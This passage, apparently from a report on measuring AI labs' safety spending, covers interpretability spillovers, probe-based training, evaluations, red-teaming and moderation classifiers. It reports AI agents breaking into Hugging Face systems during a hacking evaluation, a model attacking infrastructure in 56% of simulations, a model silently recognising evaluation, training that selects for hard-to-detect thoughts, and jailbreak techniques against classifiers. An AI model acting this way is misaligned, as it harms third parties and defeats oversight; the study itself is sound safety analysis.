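H3's design also helped with real text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of the same size and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. A version of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, scoring 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on the puzzles, scored 19.8 with two attention layers, so the insight from induction heads added very little in these mixed models.

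Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 work, then designed Mamba with Albert Gu. Their paper, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), cites Anthropic's research and describes building on intuition from the induction-head puzzle and a related copying task. Earlier state space models updated their memory in the same way for every token, whereas Mamba's update depends on the token, so the model can keep a name and drop filler. With 3 billion parameters, it matched transformers twice its size.

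Methods descended from Mamba are now used in very large models. Gated DeltaNet improved on Mamba's successor, and *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) extended it into Kimi Delta Attention. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI announced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on that method. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three of every four attention layers use it, and Moonshot says all its changes combined made training about 2.5 times as efficient.

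The influence of interpretability on H3 and Mamba is well documented because their designers described it. For later architectures, the evidence is mostly that they descend from earlier ones. The puzzles are also older than the research on induction heads. *Zoology* (2023) calls the use of such findings in new architectures "mechanistic design", but it also traces work on associative recall back to 1969. Anthropic contributed a reason to think that this old puzzle mattered for language models. Designers might have reached that conclusion without Anthropic, though perhaps later. They still find the puzzle useful, and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) includes an induction-head test of its new design.

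Safety researchers have argued about whether such spillovers make interpretability harmful. One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, said that no advance of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Kimi K3 has since weakened that argument. Another commenter thought the field was probably net-negative, because capabilities research is easier than alignment and has more people ready to exploit a new finding. A third said this may not follow, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if many already exist, while a single workable method could matter a great deal to a field that has none. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the value of a thriving research field outweighed some capabilities externalities.

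The safety benefits have also been slow to come. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists H3 among the field's successes but says interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation). As far as the public knows, neither finding the problem nor fixing it required looking inside the model.

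An auditor should probably still count the induction-heads research as safety work. Interpretability is on most lists of safety topics, and the resources went into understanding models. The effect test is already hard to apply to research that changes no model, and it would not capture the capability gains because they appeared at other organisations, some of them years later.

### Interpretability as a training tool

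Some developers now want to use interpretability directly in training, with capability gains as an intended result. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wrote in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that it aims to align the training process and get models to learn from fewer examples. It expects the same approach to achieve both.

Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak. Ordinary training makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into parts, labels them in plain language and tries to keep only the parts that improve maths. A lab could use this method to stop a model from picking up deceptive habits, or simply to make it better at maths with the same data.

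Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning against hallucinations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for instance to detect that the model is unsure of a claim. After training, the model hallucinated less and the probe still worked as a monitor. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training could not easily learn to fool the probe.

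The main objection to using interpretability in training is that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning about this. Many researchers would therefore use interpretability only to test finished models. Anthropic used it this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

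Nanda defended the research in February 2026 in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. He argued that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal proxies are worse than others. He didn't expect frontier labs to use the technique soon, because changing their training systems would be a "massive pain", though a commenter thought the changes would take a few days. Another point made in the discussion was that a reward model in RLHF is already much like a probe, since it typically adds a simple scoring layer to a language model's final internal state.

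Nanda counts preventing reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) as both safety and capabilities work, and training a model to write tidier code as purely capabilities work. He guesses that training for tidier code would do much less damage to auditing tools than training a model not to deceive. If he is right, a project with a sincere safety purpose could make models harder to check than a commercial project would. An auditor who compared only safety and capability scores would miss this effect.

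### Better graders and automated researchers

Oversight research looks for ways to judge a model's work when people can't easily do so themselves. For example, one model might point out errors in another's code to a human reviewer. A better grader lets a lab catch more bad answers and also provides a better training signal for reinforcement learning.

Consider a model that gets half of a set of hard questions right. It answers each question twice, independently, and the lab trains it on whichever answer a grader prefers. Both answers are right a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right half the time. If the grader picks the right one in those cases with probability *a*, the share of correct answers in the training data is

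*0.25 + 0.5a*

A grader with an *a* of 60% gives training data that is 55% correct, and one with an *a* of 90% gives data that is 70% correct. The better grader would also be more useful for checking the model's work after release. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* mentions a similar overlap in process supervision, which grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Researchers have mostly tried it on maths problems, where better grading makes the model better at maths.

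The overlap is smaller when the grader looks for something that customers would never notice. A grader that spots hidden sabotage in otherwise excellent code may not make the next model better at programming. A lab can also divide the costs by use. The compute for running a grader as a monitor can count as safety work even if another part of the company uses the same grader to supply rewards for training a coding product.

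Labs face the same problem when they use AI agents as alignment researchers. An agent that can plan, code, run and interpret an experiment can do so on almost any topic in machine learning. It may be more useful for capabilities research, where a single number often measures success, such as how well a model predicts text. It is much harder to judge whether an alignment idea would work on a future, more capable model.

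An alignment team might spend 1,000 chip-hours building such an agent and then use it for 2,000, while the pretraining team uses it for 8,000. Counting all 11,000 as safety work because the alignment team built the agent would be absurd. Counting only the construction and the alignment team's own use gives 3,000. Dividing the construction hours in proportion to use gives 2,200. This is the fairest figure, but the lab can calculate it only after the other teams have used the agent, and only with records of what each agent was doing.

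### Scaling inside OpenAI's safety team

OpenAI's early work on scaling is the hardest historical case. Between 2019 and 2020, its researchers built GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, and studied how performance depends on size. They found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's prediction error and the resources used to train it. A simple version is

*error = k × compute⁻ᵇ*

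where *k* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%. A lab that knows this can predict the benefit of a huge training run before paying for it.

Several people who did this work later founded Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation, the co-founders say the scaling work was done within the safety team that Dario Amodei started at OpenAI. They give three safety reasons for it. Language models seemed a promising way to build AI that understood people's unspoken knowledge and values. RLHF needed smarter models than were available, which one co-founder calls "the whole reason for scaling these models up". They also thought that forecasting AI trends would help get them, and safety, taken seriously.

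If we accept this account, the work passes the purpose test. But the founders gave it years later, when they were running a company with a clear interest in presenting scaling and safety as inseparable, so an auditor would want the 2019 proposals. The test also applies to the people who approved the work, and OpenAI's leaders may have had different reasons from the researchers for spending so much on a larger model.

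The team test also supports counting it, at least the part done within the safety team. That team's safety research is hard to separate from its other work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders describe a group that was known for GPT-3 and scaling laws and had also done a lot of safety research together.

The effect test gives the opposite result for GPT-3. The training run directly produced a far more capable model, so the capability gain was not a side effect. The scaling laws are a less clear case, because studying trends doesn't itself improve a model. They helped people forecast AI progress, which is useful to governments and safety researchers, but they also showed every developer that spending more on compute would probably produce better models.

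Safety's share of compute depends heavily on whether GPT-3's training counts as safety work along with InstructGPT's, because GPT-3's took about 60 times as much compute. In a lab that had done nothing else, the share would be 100% if both runs counted and 1.6% if only InstructGPT's did.

The founders' defenders can say, as Christiano did of RLHF, that others would have done the work anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to go first. Critics reply that Google was slow to invest in large language models even after GPT-3, and that publishing the results encouraged competitors. An auditor should care more that GPT-3's training was capabilities work, judged by its main result, whatever its purpose. If a training run counted as safety work because later safety research needed the model, nearly all pretraining would count, since almost every experiment on RLHF or interpretability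 starts from a pretrained model.

### Needing a capable model and making one

Labs often argue that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic said in 2023 that this was a major reason it existed. In 2026, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, tested the idea on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The contributor used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how much each one's central result depended on capable AI, and it could score 477 of them.

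| Score | What the central result required | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Models behind the frontier, though stronger ones improved the work | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Frontier models | 13 | 2.7% |

The median score was 3 for evaluations and benchmarks, 2 for interpretability and 1 for theory. The share of papers that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, although the 2025 figure represents only about five papers. This dependence was more common in the most cited quarter of the papers (7.3%) and in work from frontier labs (6.1%).

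These scores are rough. The analyst labelled ten papers and gave five the same score as the model, and every disagreement was between a 2 and a 3. The low figure for frontier dependence is therefore more reliable than the split between the middle categories. The data also omit unpublished research inside labs, which probably depends more on frontier models.

An auditor could not tell, even from a perfect score, whether a project made AI more capable. Interpretability research mostly scored 1 or 2, but it produced the findings behind H3.

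| Project | Needs a frontier model | Makes models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about reward hacking | No | No |
| Designing H3 | No | Yes |
| Testing whether a monitor can catch a model skilled at evading it | Yes | No |
| Training a frontier model with a better grader of scientific work | Yes | Yes |

The resources used to build a frontier model also don't count as safety resources just because safety research needs the model. If the monitoring test uses 500 chip-hours on a model that took 10 million chip-hours to train, and the company would have trained that model for its customers anyway, the test adds only 500 chip-hours to the numerator.

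## Dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming

A lab that reports using 500 chip-hours for "evaluation" may have been testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it answers customers politely. "Red-teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, is just as vague. The weakness could be a filter that lets dangerous requests through or a tendency to tell offensive jokes. An auditor has to separate three activities.

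| Activity | What the testers want to know | Version of the model | Usual response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | How much harm could the model help to cause? | Few or no refusals, and the best available tools | Stronger safeguards, or a delay |
| Testing safeguards | Can someone get past the protections? | All protections switched on | Repairs to the protections |
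| Product testing | Does the model work well for customers? | The version that customers will use | More training, or a bug fix |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming, and ordinary benchmarks of reasoning and other skills. In tests of hacking ability, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set and none of 13 from a newer one, and the company decided that the model had not reached a critical level. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break Google's content rules. But the card's list of safety evaluations includes the tone in which the model refuses requests, which has more to do with customer service than with danger. An auditor who counted everything on that list would count some product testing as safety work.

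Capability tests and safeguard tests are easy to confuse because both can involve asking a model for something dangerous. If the model doesn't explain how to make a toxin, it may be unable to, or a filter may have stopped it. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter, so the public would be protected only if the model lacked the capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, therefore recommends testing models both with and without their safeguards, and found that companies' reports rarely included both.

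OpenAI tested its model Astra for dangerous capabilities and tested its safeguards before releasing it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a separate safeguard test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

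### Why testers try to raise the score

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that testers will notice warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. Both premises fail if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

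Suppose a model has the skill to complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes 40%. During the test, the model refuses 40% of the tasks on ethical grounds, and a software bug ruins a quarter of the remaining attempts. The score is

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 22.5%*

The developer would conclude that the model was well below the threshold, while a criminal who got around the refusals and had working software would get the full 50%.

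Elicitation aims to close this gap by drawing out a model's best performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments to elicitation in seven. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning a model to improve the capability being tested. OpenAI's treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

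METR (2024) has published a procedure for this work. Testers first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with software that lets it run commands and manage long tasks. They then practise on a development set of tasks and sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work almost everywhere. For example, the model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions. Testers fix these even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
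- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to fix them during practice, but leave any that appear in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of time. Testers can treat these like spurious failures, or fix them in practice and accept any that remain.

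Finally, the testers state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

The tools a model is given can greatly affect the results of an evaluation. Anthropic reported that language models without special training in cybersecurity could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks of dozens of computers when given a new toolkit. Testers who left out the toolkit could easily have missed this. Evaluations also have to be repeated, because better tools and training methods can make an existing model more dangerous, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out.

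Elicitation looks a lot like capabilities work, since both involve building tools and training a model until it succeeds at harder tasks. Methods developed for one can also be used for the other. METR offers simple agents for its tests but expects labs to have significantly better ones, and a lab's best agent may well come from its product team. If the evaluators borrow that agent, only the effort of adapting it to the test counts as safety work.

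### Reusing test environments for training

Testing an AI agent and training it with reinforcement learning both require an environment, such as a simulated computer network, with tasks to attempt and a grader that scores the results. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that labs can use the same environment for benchmarking, reinforcement learning or producing examples for a model to imitate. An employee at one company that builds environments estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

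A dangerous-capability test is useful for reinforcement learning only if the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, because the training compares successful attempts with failed ones. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. The 13 newer hacking challenges that Gemini 3 Pro could not solve would probably have been poor training material for that model. A test therefore becomes more useful for training when models start to pass it, which is also when the danger it measures begins to look real.

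Labs and evaluators have rules for keeping tests and training apart. METR says developers should not train models on solutions to its test tasks, and recommends filtering out training documents that may contain them. Google distinguishes the tests that developers use during training from "assurance evaluations", which a separate group runs on strictly managed datasets. DeepSeek uses one platform for training and evaluation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes separate accounts for the agents that build environments and the agents that work in them, and a cleaning step that removes leftover reference answers.

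*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that ran outside organisations' tests on a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test prompts, so it could not train on them.

These precautions are mainly meant to keep scores meaningful. A lab could follow METR's rule about solutions and still write new tasks for the same simulated network, then train its next model on them. Except in the double-blind pilot, where Google never has the test material, the rules do little to stop a capabilities team from borrowing an evaluator's environments or tools.

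Even the narrower aim of keeping answers out of training data is hard. HCAST is a set of software tasks that METR uses to measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. OpenAI had similar worries, so it followed its ExploitBench test with an internal version based on 20 newer flaws. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that labs should share sensitive tests privately with governments, other labs and outside evaluators, and publish only a small sample.

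Reuse also affects how a lab accounts for its spending on tasks. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each one. If an evaluation team buys 100 tasks at $1,000 each and a product team later trains on them, the lab could divide the $100,000 purchase between the two uses. The roughly $240,000 spent on training compute belongs to capabilities work, whichever team bought the tasks.

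### Whether measuring danger is safety work

OpenAI's testing of its Astra model is a good example of capability evaluations leading to protective measures. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, August 7, 2026) reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had a "critical" level of hacking ability. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, which convinced OpenAI that the model had reached the critical level.

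OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training also contributed to the delay. It paused the training after agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Astra was not one of the agents. Evaluations can therefore do harm, and an auditor should not assume that all time spent on them improves safety. OpenAI responded to the incident by building a test of whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the simulations, while Astra never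 did.

Capability evaluations only measure risk. A model is equally dangerous before and after its developer learns what it can do, so some critics say evaluations shouldn't count as safety work. But a hospital counts blood tests as health care, even though they don't cure anyone, because doctors use the results to choose treatments.

The comparison holds only if somebody would act on the result. Axios notes that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, then rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Because companies can change how they will respond to a worrying score, an auditor could ask whether the lab wrote down before the test which results would change its plans. If it did, the test would count as safety work even if it found nothing alarming, since the lab could not have known that in advance.

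Another objection is that evaluators give developers something to aim for. Critics have said this of METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, because the ability to carry out long projects in software and AI research is among those that many safety researchers least want labs to pursue. Defenders of the graph reply that companies were already aiming for AI that improves itself, whereas the public didn't know how close it might be. They add that if the graph's main effect were to drive investment, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents and setting targets for task length. That is a reasonable test of the graph's influence, although a company could pursue the same target privately.

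Dangerous-capability scores can also work as advertising. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* said that Astra "drastically outperforms" GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Readers could take these numbers as a warning or as a reason to subscribe. Marcus made a similar complaint about the publicity around Mythos. But if a lab kept its results secret to avoid the suspicion of hype, outsiders would have no way to check its decisions.

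None of these objections justifies excluding capability tests altogether. If a lab runs a test to decide how to protect people from a model, the test and the elicitation it needs are safety work. Using the score in a launch campaign is marketing, and training a later model to beat it is capabilities work.

### Anthropic's automated red-teaming goal

Testing safeguards has a stronger claim to be safety work, because a lab can repair the weaknesses that testers find. Anthropic's automated system for attacking its own classifiers is a recent example. The company set a goal for this work on February 19, 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. As originally worded in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the goal was an internal method that could match or exceed the combined ability of hundreds of bounty hunters to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic wanted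 to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those a bounty programme can imitate, including teams working for governments.

Anthropic compared the system with its bounty programme on the same eight questions the bounty hunters had worked on, using three generations of the classifiers that protect its products. The system's result beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied with it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

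The goal was for the internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings. Anthropic set this standard and also judged that the system had met it, marking the goal complete on October 6. It has promised a more detailed account.

The result is impressive but narrower than the goal, because the comparison covered only biological classifiers and the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. The 24 combinations are also not independent trials, because the same eight questions appear three times. Comparing the best results also doesn't show how many different weaknesses each side found. If the bounty hunters found ten weaknesses in a classifier and the system found one more serious weakness, the system would win the comparison, but a company that relied on the system alone could leave the other ten unfixed.

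An auditor can classify this as safety work without settling those questions, because its purpose and subject are both protective and finding holes in a weapons filter adds little to a model's general abilities. Automation is harder to account for because it replaces outsiders' time with Anthropic's compute. If the company automated the search and stopped paying bounties, the share of its compute used for safety could rise even if it found the same weaknesses as before.

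### Staff hours and outside testers

Much of the work behind a capability test takes very little computing power. Before testing whether Gemini 3 Pro could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind had to work out how an attack with such weapons might happen. It drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own staff.

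A hypothetical lab has 1,000 research staff and uses 100,000 chip-hours a week. Thirty people plan and run its dangerous-capability and safeguard tests, which use 500 of those chip-hours. The lab then automates half of their work with a system that uses another 2,000 chip-hours, and moves 15 of the 30 people to product research.

| | Testing's share of research staff | Testing's share of compute |
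|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| After automation | 1.5% | 2.5% |

If total compute stays the same, testing's share of staff halves while its share of compute rises fivefold. Neither share measures the quality of the tests. Converting chip-hours into staff hours would require prices for both, so reporting the two figures side by side is clearer.

Outside bodies do some of the testing, and often the lab doesn't pay for it. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* gives the example of LAB-Bench and Cybench, two benchmarks Coefficient Giving helped to fund. The UK and US governments' AI safety institutes used them to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Adding the cost of the benchmarks or the institutes' staff to Anthropic's numerator would credit the company with money it didn't spend.

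The company's own contribution should still count. Its staff may spend weeks preparing access to a model and answering testers' questions, and it may provide free computing time or pay a fee. Analysts should count fees as spending but leave the testers out of the company's headcount. An industry-wide total should count a fee only once if it appears in both the company's accounts and the tester's.

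Calculating the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety will become more complicated as labs let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a deadline of December 15, 2026, for a policy proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should fund them. Two labs could give evaluators the same access and get equally thorough tests, yet report different shares because one paid for the work and the other relied on a government grant.

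## Trust and safety and misuse prevention

Trust and safety teams write the rules for using a product, look for people who break them and decide how to respond. AI companies also run filters that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making biological weapons. Both jobs grow with the number of customers, so a successful product can change the share of a lab's resources that counts as safety work even if its safety research stays the same.

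### What the teams do

At Anthropic, one department, Safeguards, does all of this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team with experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the usage policy and asks specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test it with difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic used one of these tests to examine when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner that sent people with election questions to a more reliable source.

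Much of the work resembles moderation at a social network. Safeguards staff ban accounts, block fraudulent sign-ups and look for accounts that work together to spread propaganda. The company also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material, using short codes calculated from each file. It reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit.

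Some of the people came from online platforms too. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and worked at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography. His team investigates the worst cases of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators study what an attacker did, try to identify the attacker, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's defences.

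Other tasks are specific to AI. A social network mostly moderates what users show each other, whereas an AI company also has to control what its own product writes. Instructions for a weapon could do harm even if only one person reads them, so the company has to stop the answer before the model finishes it rather than remove it later. It also has to expect jailbreaks.

An AI company can also change how the product behaves. Anthropic's Safeguards staff worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who may harm themselves, and passed the lessons to the team that trains the model.

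The same software can do safety work or ordinary content moderation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced free models that sort content according to any written policy. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating. An auditor would therefore need to know which policy a classifier was enforcing before counting its compute as safety work.

### The path of one request

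Suppose a user asks Claude for help with making a nerve agent. Anthropic's public descriptions suggest that the request would go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Staff time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff write rules, and researchers train classifiers to apply them | High | Moderate, for each new version |
| First check | A probe monitors Claude's internal activity | None | Almost none |
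| Second check | A larger classifier examines the exchange if the probe flags it | None | Probably most of the running cost |
| Response | Claude answers normally or stops | None | Little |
| Account review | Software and staff look for a pattern of violations, and may warn or ban the user | Moderate | Some |
| Appeal | A banned user asks Anthropic to reconsider | Moderate | Little |
| Investigation | Threat-intelligence staff study the most serious cases | High for each case | Some |

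*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic prepares its classifiers before users send any requests. Researchers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which allows high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers about both permitted and forbidden subjects, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Researchers train the classifiers on the results. This preparation uses research compute, unlike the later checks on each request.

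Anthropic's enforcement figures give some idea of the staff time enforcement takes. They cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 |
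| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

In the last of these periods, Anthropic banned nearly 8,000 accounts a day, so software must have made most of the decisions. A person is more likely to review appeals. If each appeal took ten minutes, 52,000 would occupy about ten full-time staff for six months.

### What the classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary customer traffic.

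A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that needed much less compute. They first replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that checks both together, because attackers had learned to write prompts that made a harmful answer look innocent on its own. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one.

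In that version, the small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, but it had to screen everything. Its share of the total cost was

*(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 0.1) = 77%*

To reduce compute further, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe, which needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Anthropic had earlier found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model.

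| System | Reported change in cost | Implied overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | – | 23.7% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 50% more than the original | 36% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5.4 times cheaper than the row above | 7% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | More than 40 times cheaper than the 36% system | Just under 1% |

The last column is a rough calculation, since the researchers changed the underlying models along the way. But it is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

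The cheaper system also worked better. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and the system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. A lab that counted its classifiers as safety work would therefore have reported spending a smaller share of its resources on safety after improving them. Anthropic also says the probes build on its interpretability research, so in this case safety research made both the safeguard and the product cheaper to run.

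OpenAI said in October 2025 that a model that reasons about the company's safety policies had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Anthropic's original figure of 23.7% is a proportion of the compute used before adding the classifiers. As a proportion of the total with classifiers, it is 19% (0.237 ÷ 1.237), which is close to OpenAI's figure. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's "total compute" means the compute for running the launched product, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

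OpenAI's percentage also depends on the date, because the company often launches with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

### Whether to count it

This work arguably counts as safety work because it prevents real harm. Someone who wants to poison people and can't get instructions from a chatbot may give up, and a report to NCMEC may help the police find an abused child. Companies' own safety policies also call for some of it. Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers to meet commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic later included data retention in its safety roadmap, because deleting every customer's data immediately would make misuse much harder to detect.

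Critics can reply that moderation is a running cost of any online service, and few people would describe moderators at the gaming platform Roblox as AI safety staff. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT, Roblox and the discussion site Reddit under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, each had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and all three must comply by January 2027. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that OpenAI could face fines if it doesn't remove illegal content.

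That comparison works for spam and stolen credit cards but much less well for nerve agents, because Roblox doesn't need a filter to stop its product from explaining how to make them. The legal duty also matters only to someone asking whether the work would have happened anyway.

A second objection is that moderation isn't research, because banning an account doesn't teach anyone how to control a more capable model. This is true of most enforcement, but designing a new classifier is research by any ordinary standard, and Anthropic's authors called themselves the Safeguards Research Team. A lab could reasonably count the design of a classifier as safety research and the cost of running it as operations.

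The best compromise is to report trust and safety operations separately. A lab could say that 6% of its staff do safety research and 4% do trust and safety, instead of reporting 10% for safety. Readers can then add the two numbers or ignore the second, depending on whether they think moderation is safety work. One set of rules proposed in 2026 treats the compute for safeguard classifiers similarly.

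Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) provides some precedent for the split. It gives data on content moderation and separately describes, under "safety-by-design", the protections that come from training Claude.

Someone would still have to decide what belongs on the operations line. Blocking fraudulent sign-ups mainly protects revenue. In its latest figures, Anthropic also lists breaching its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude, as a possible reason for a ban. Amodei counts refusing to sell to companies controlled from China as a safety decision, so an auditor could defend including some of those bans.

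### What happens when users double

The imaginary lab from earlier has 1,000 employees, of whom 60 do safety research and 40 ban abusers. If its users double and it hires another 40 people to ban abusers, its combined safety share rises from 10% to 13.5%. The share for research alone falls from 6% to 5.8%, because the same 60 researchers work in a larger company. Someone who saw only the combined figure might think the lab had become more interested in safety research.

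Compute can move in either direction. Let *R* be the lab's research compute, *r* the part of it that goes to safety research, *I* the compute for answering customers, and *s* the classifiers' overhead. Then

*safety share = (r + sI) ÷ (R + I + sI)*

Suppose the lab uses 100,000 chip-hours a week on research, including 6,000 on safety, and another 50,000 on answering customers. Then the number of customers doubles.

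| Classifier overhead | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 11.0% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 3.5% |

Growth in customer compute changes safety's share of total compute even if the lab does no more safety research. The share rises with the classifiers that use more compute, because safety then takes a larger part of customer compute than of research compute, and falls with the ones that use less, because safety then takes a smaller part.

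Real workloads follow user numbers less closely than this. Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then more than doubled. Its reports to NCMEC rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. More people were probably using Claude, but Anthropic had also started to mention detection classifiers alongside its database of known images, so the rise may simply reflect better detection. The volume can be far higher at a larger service. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026.

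### Contractors and outsourced moderators

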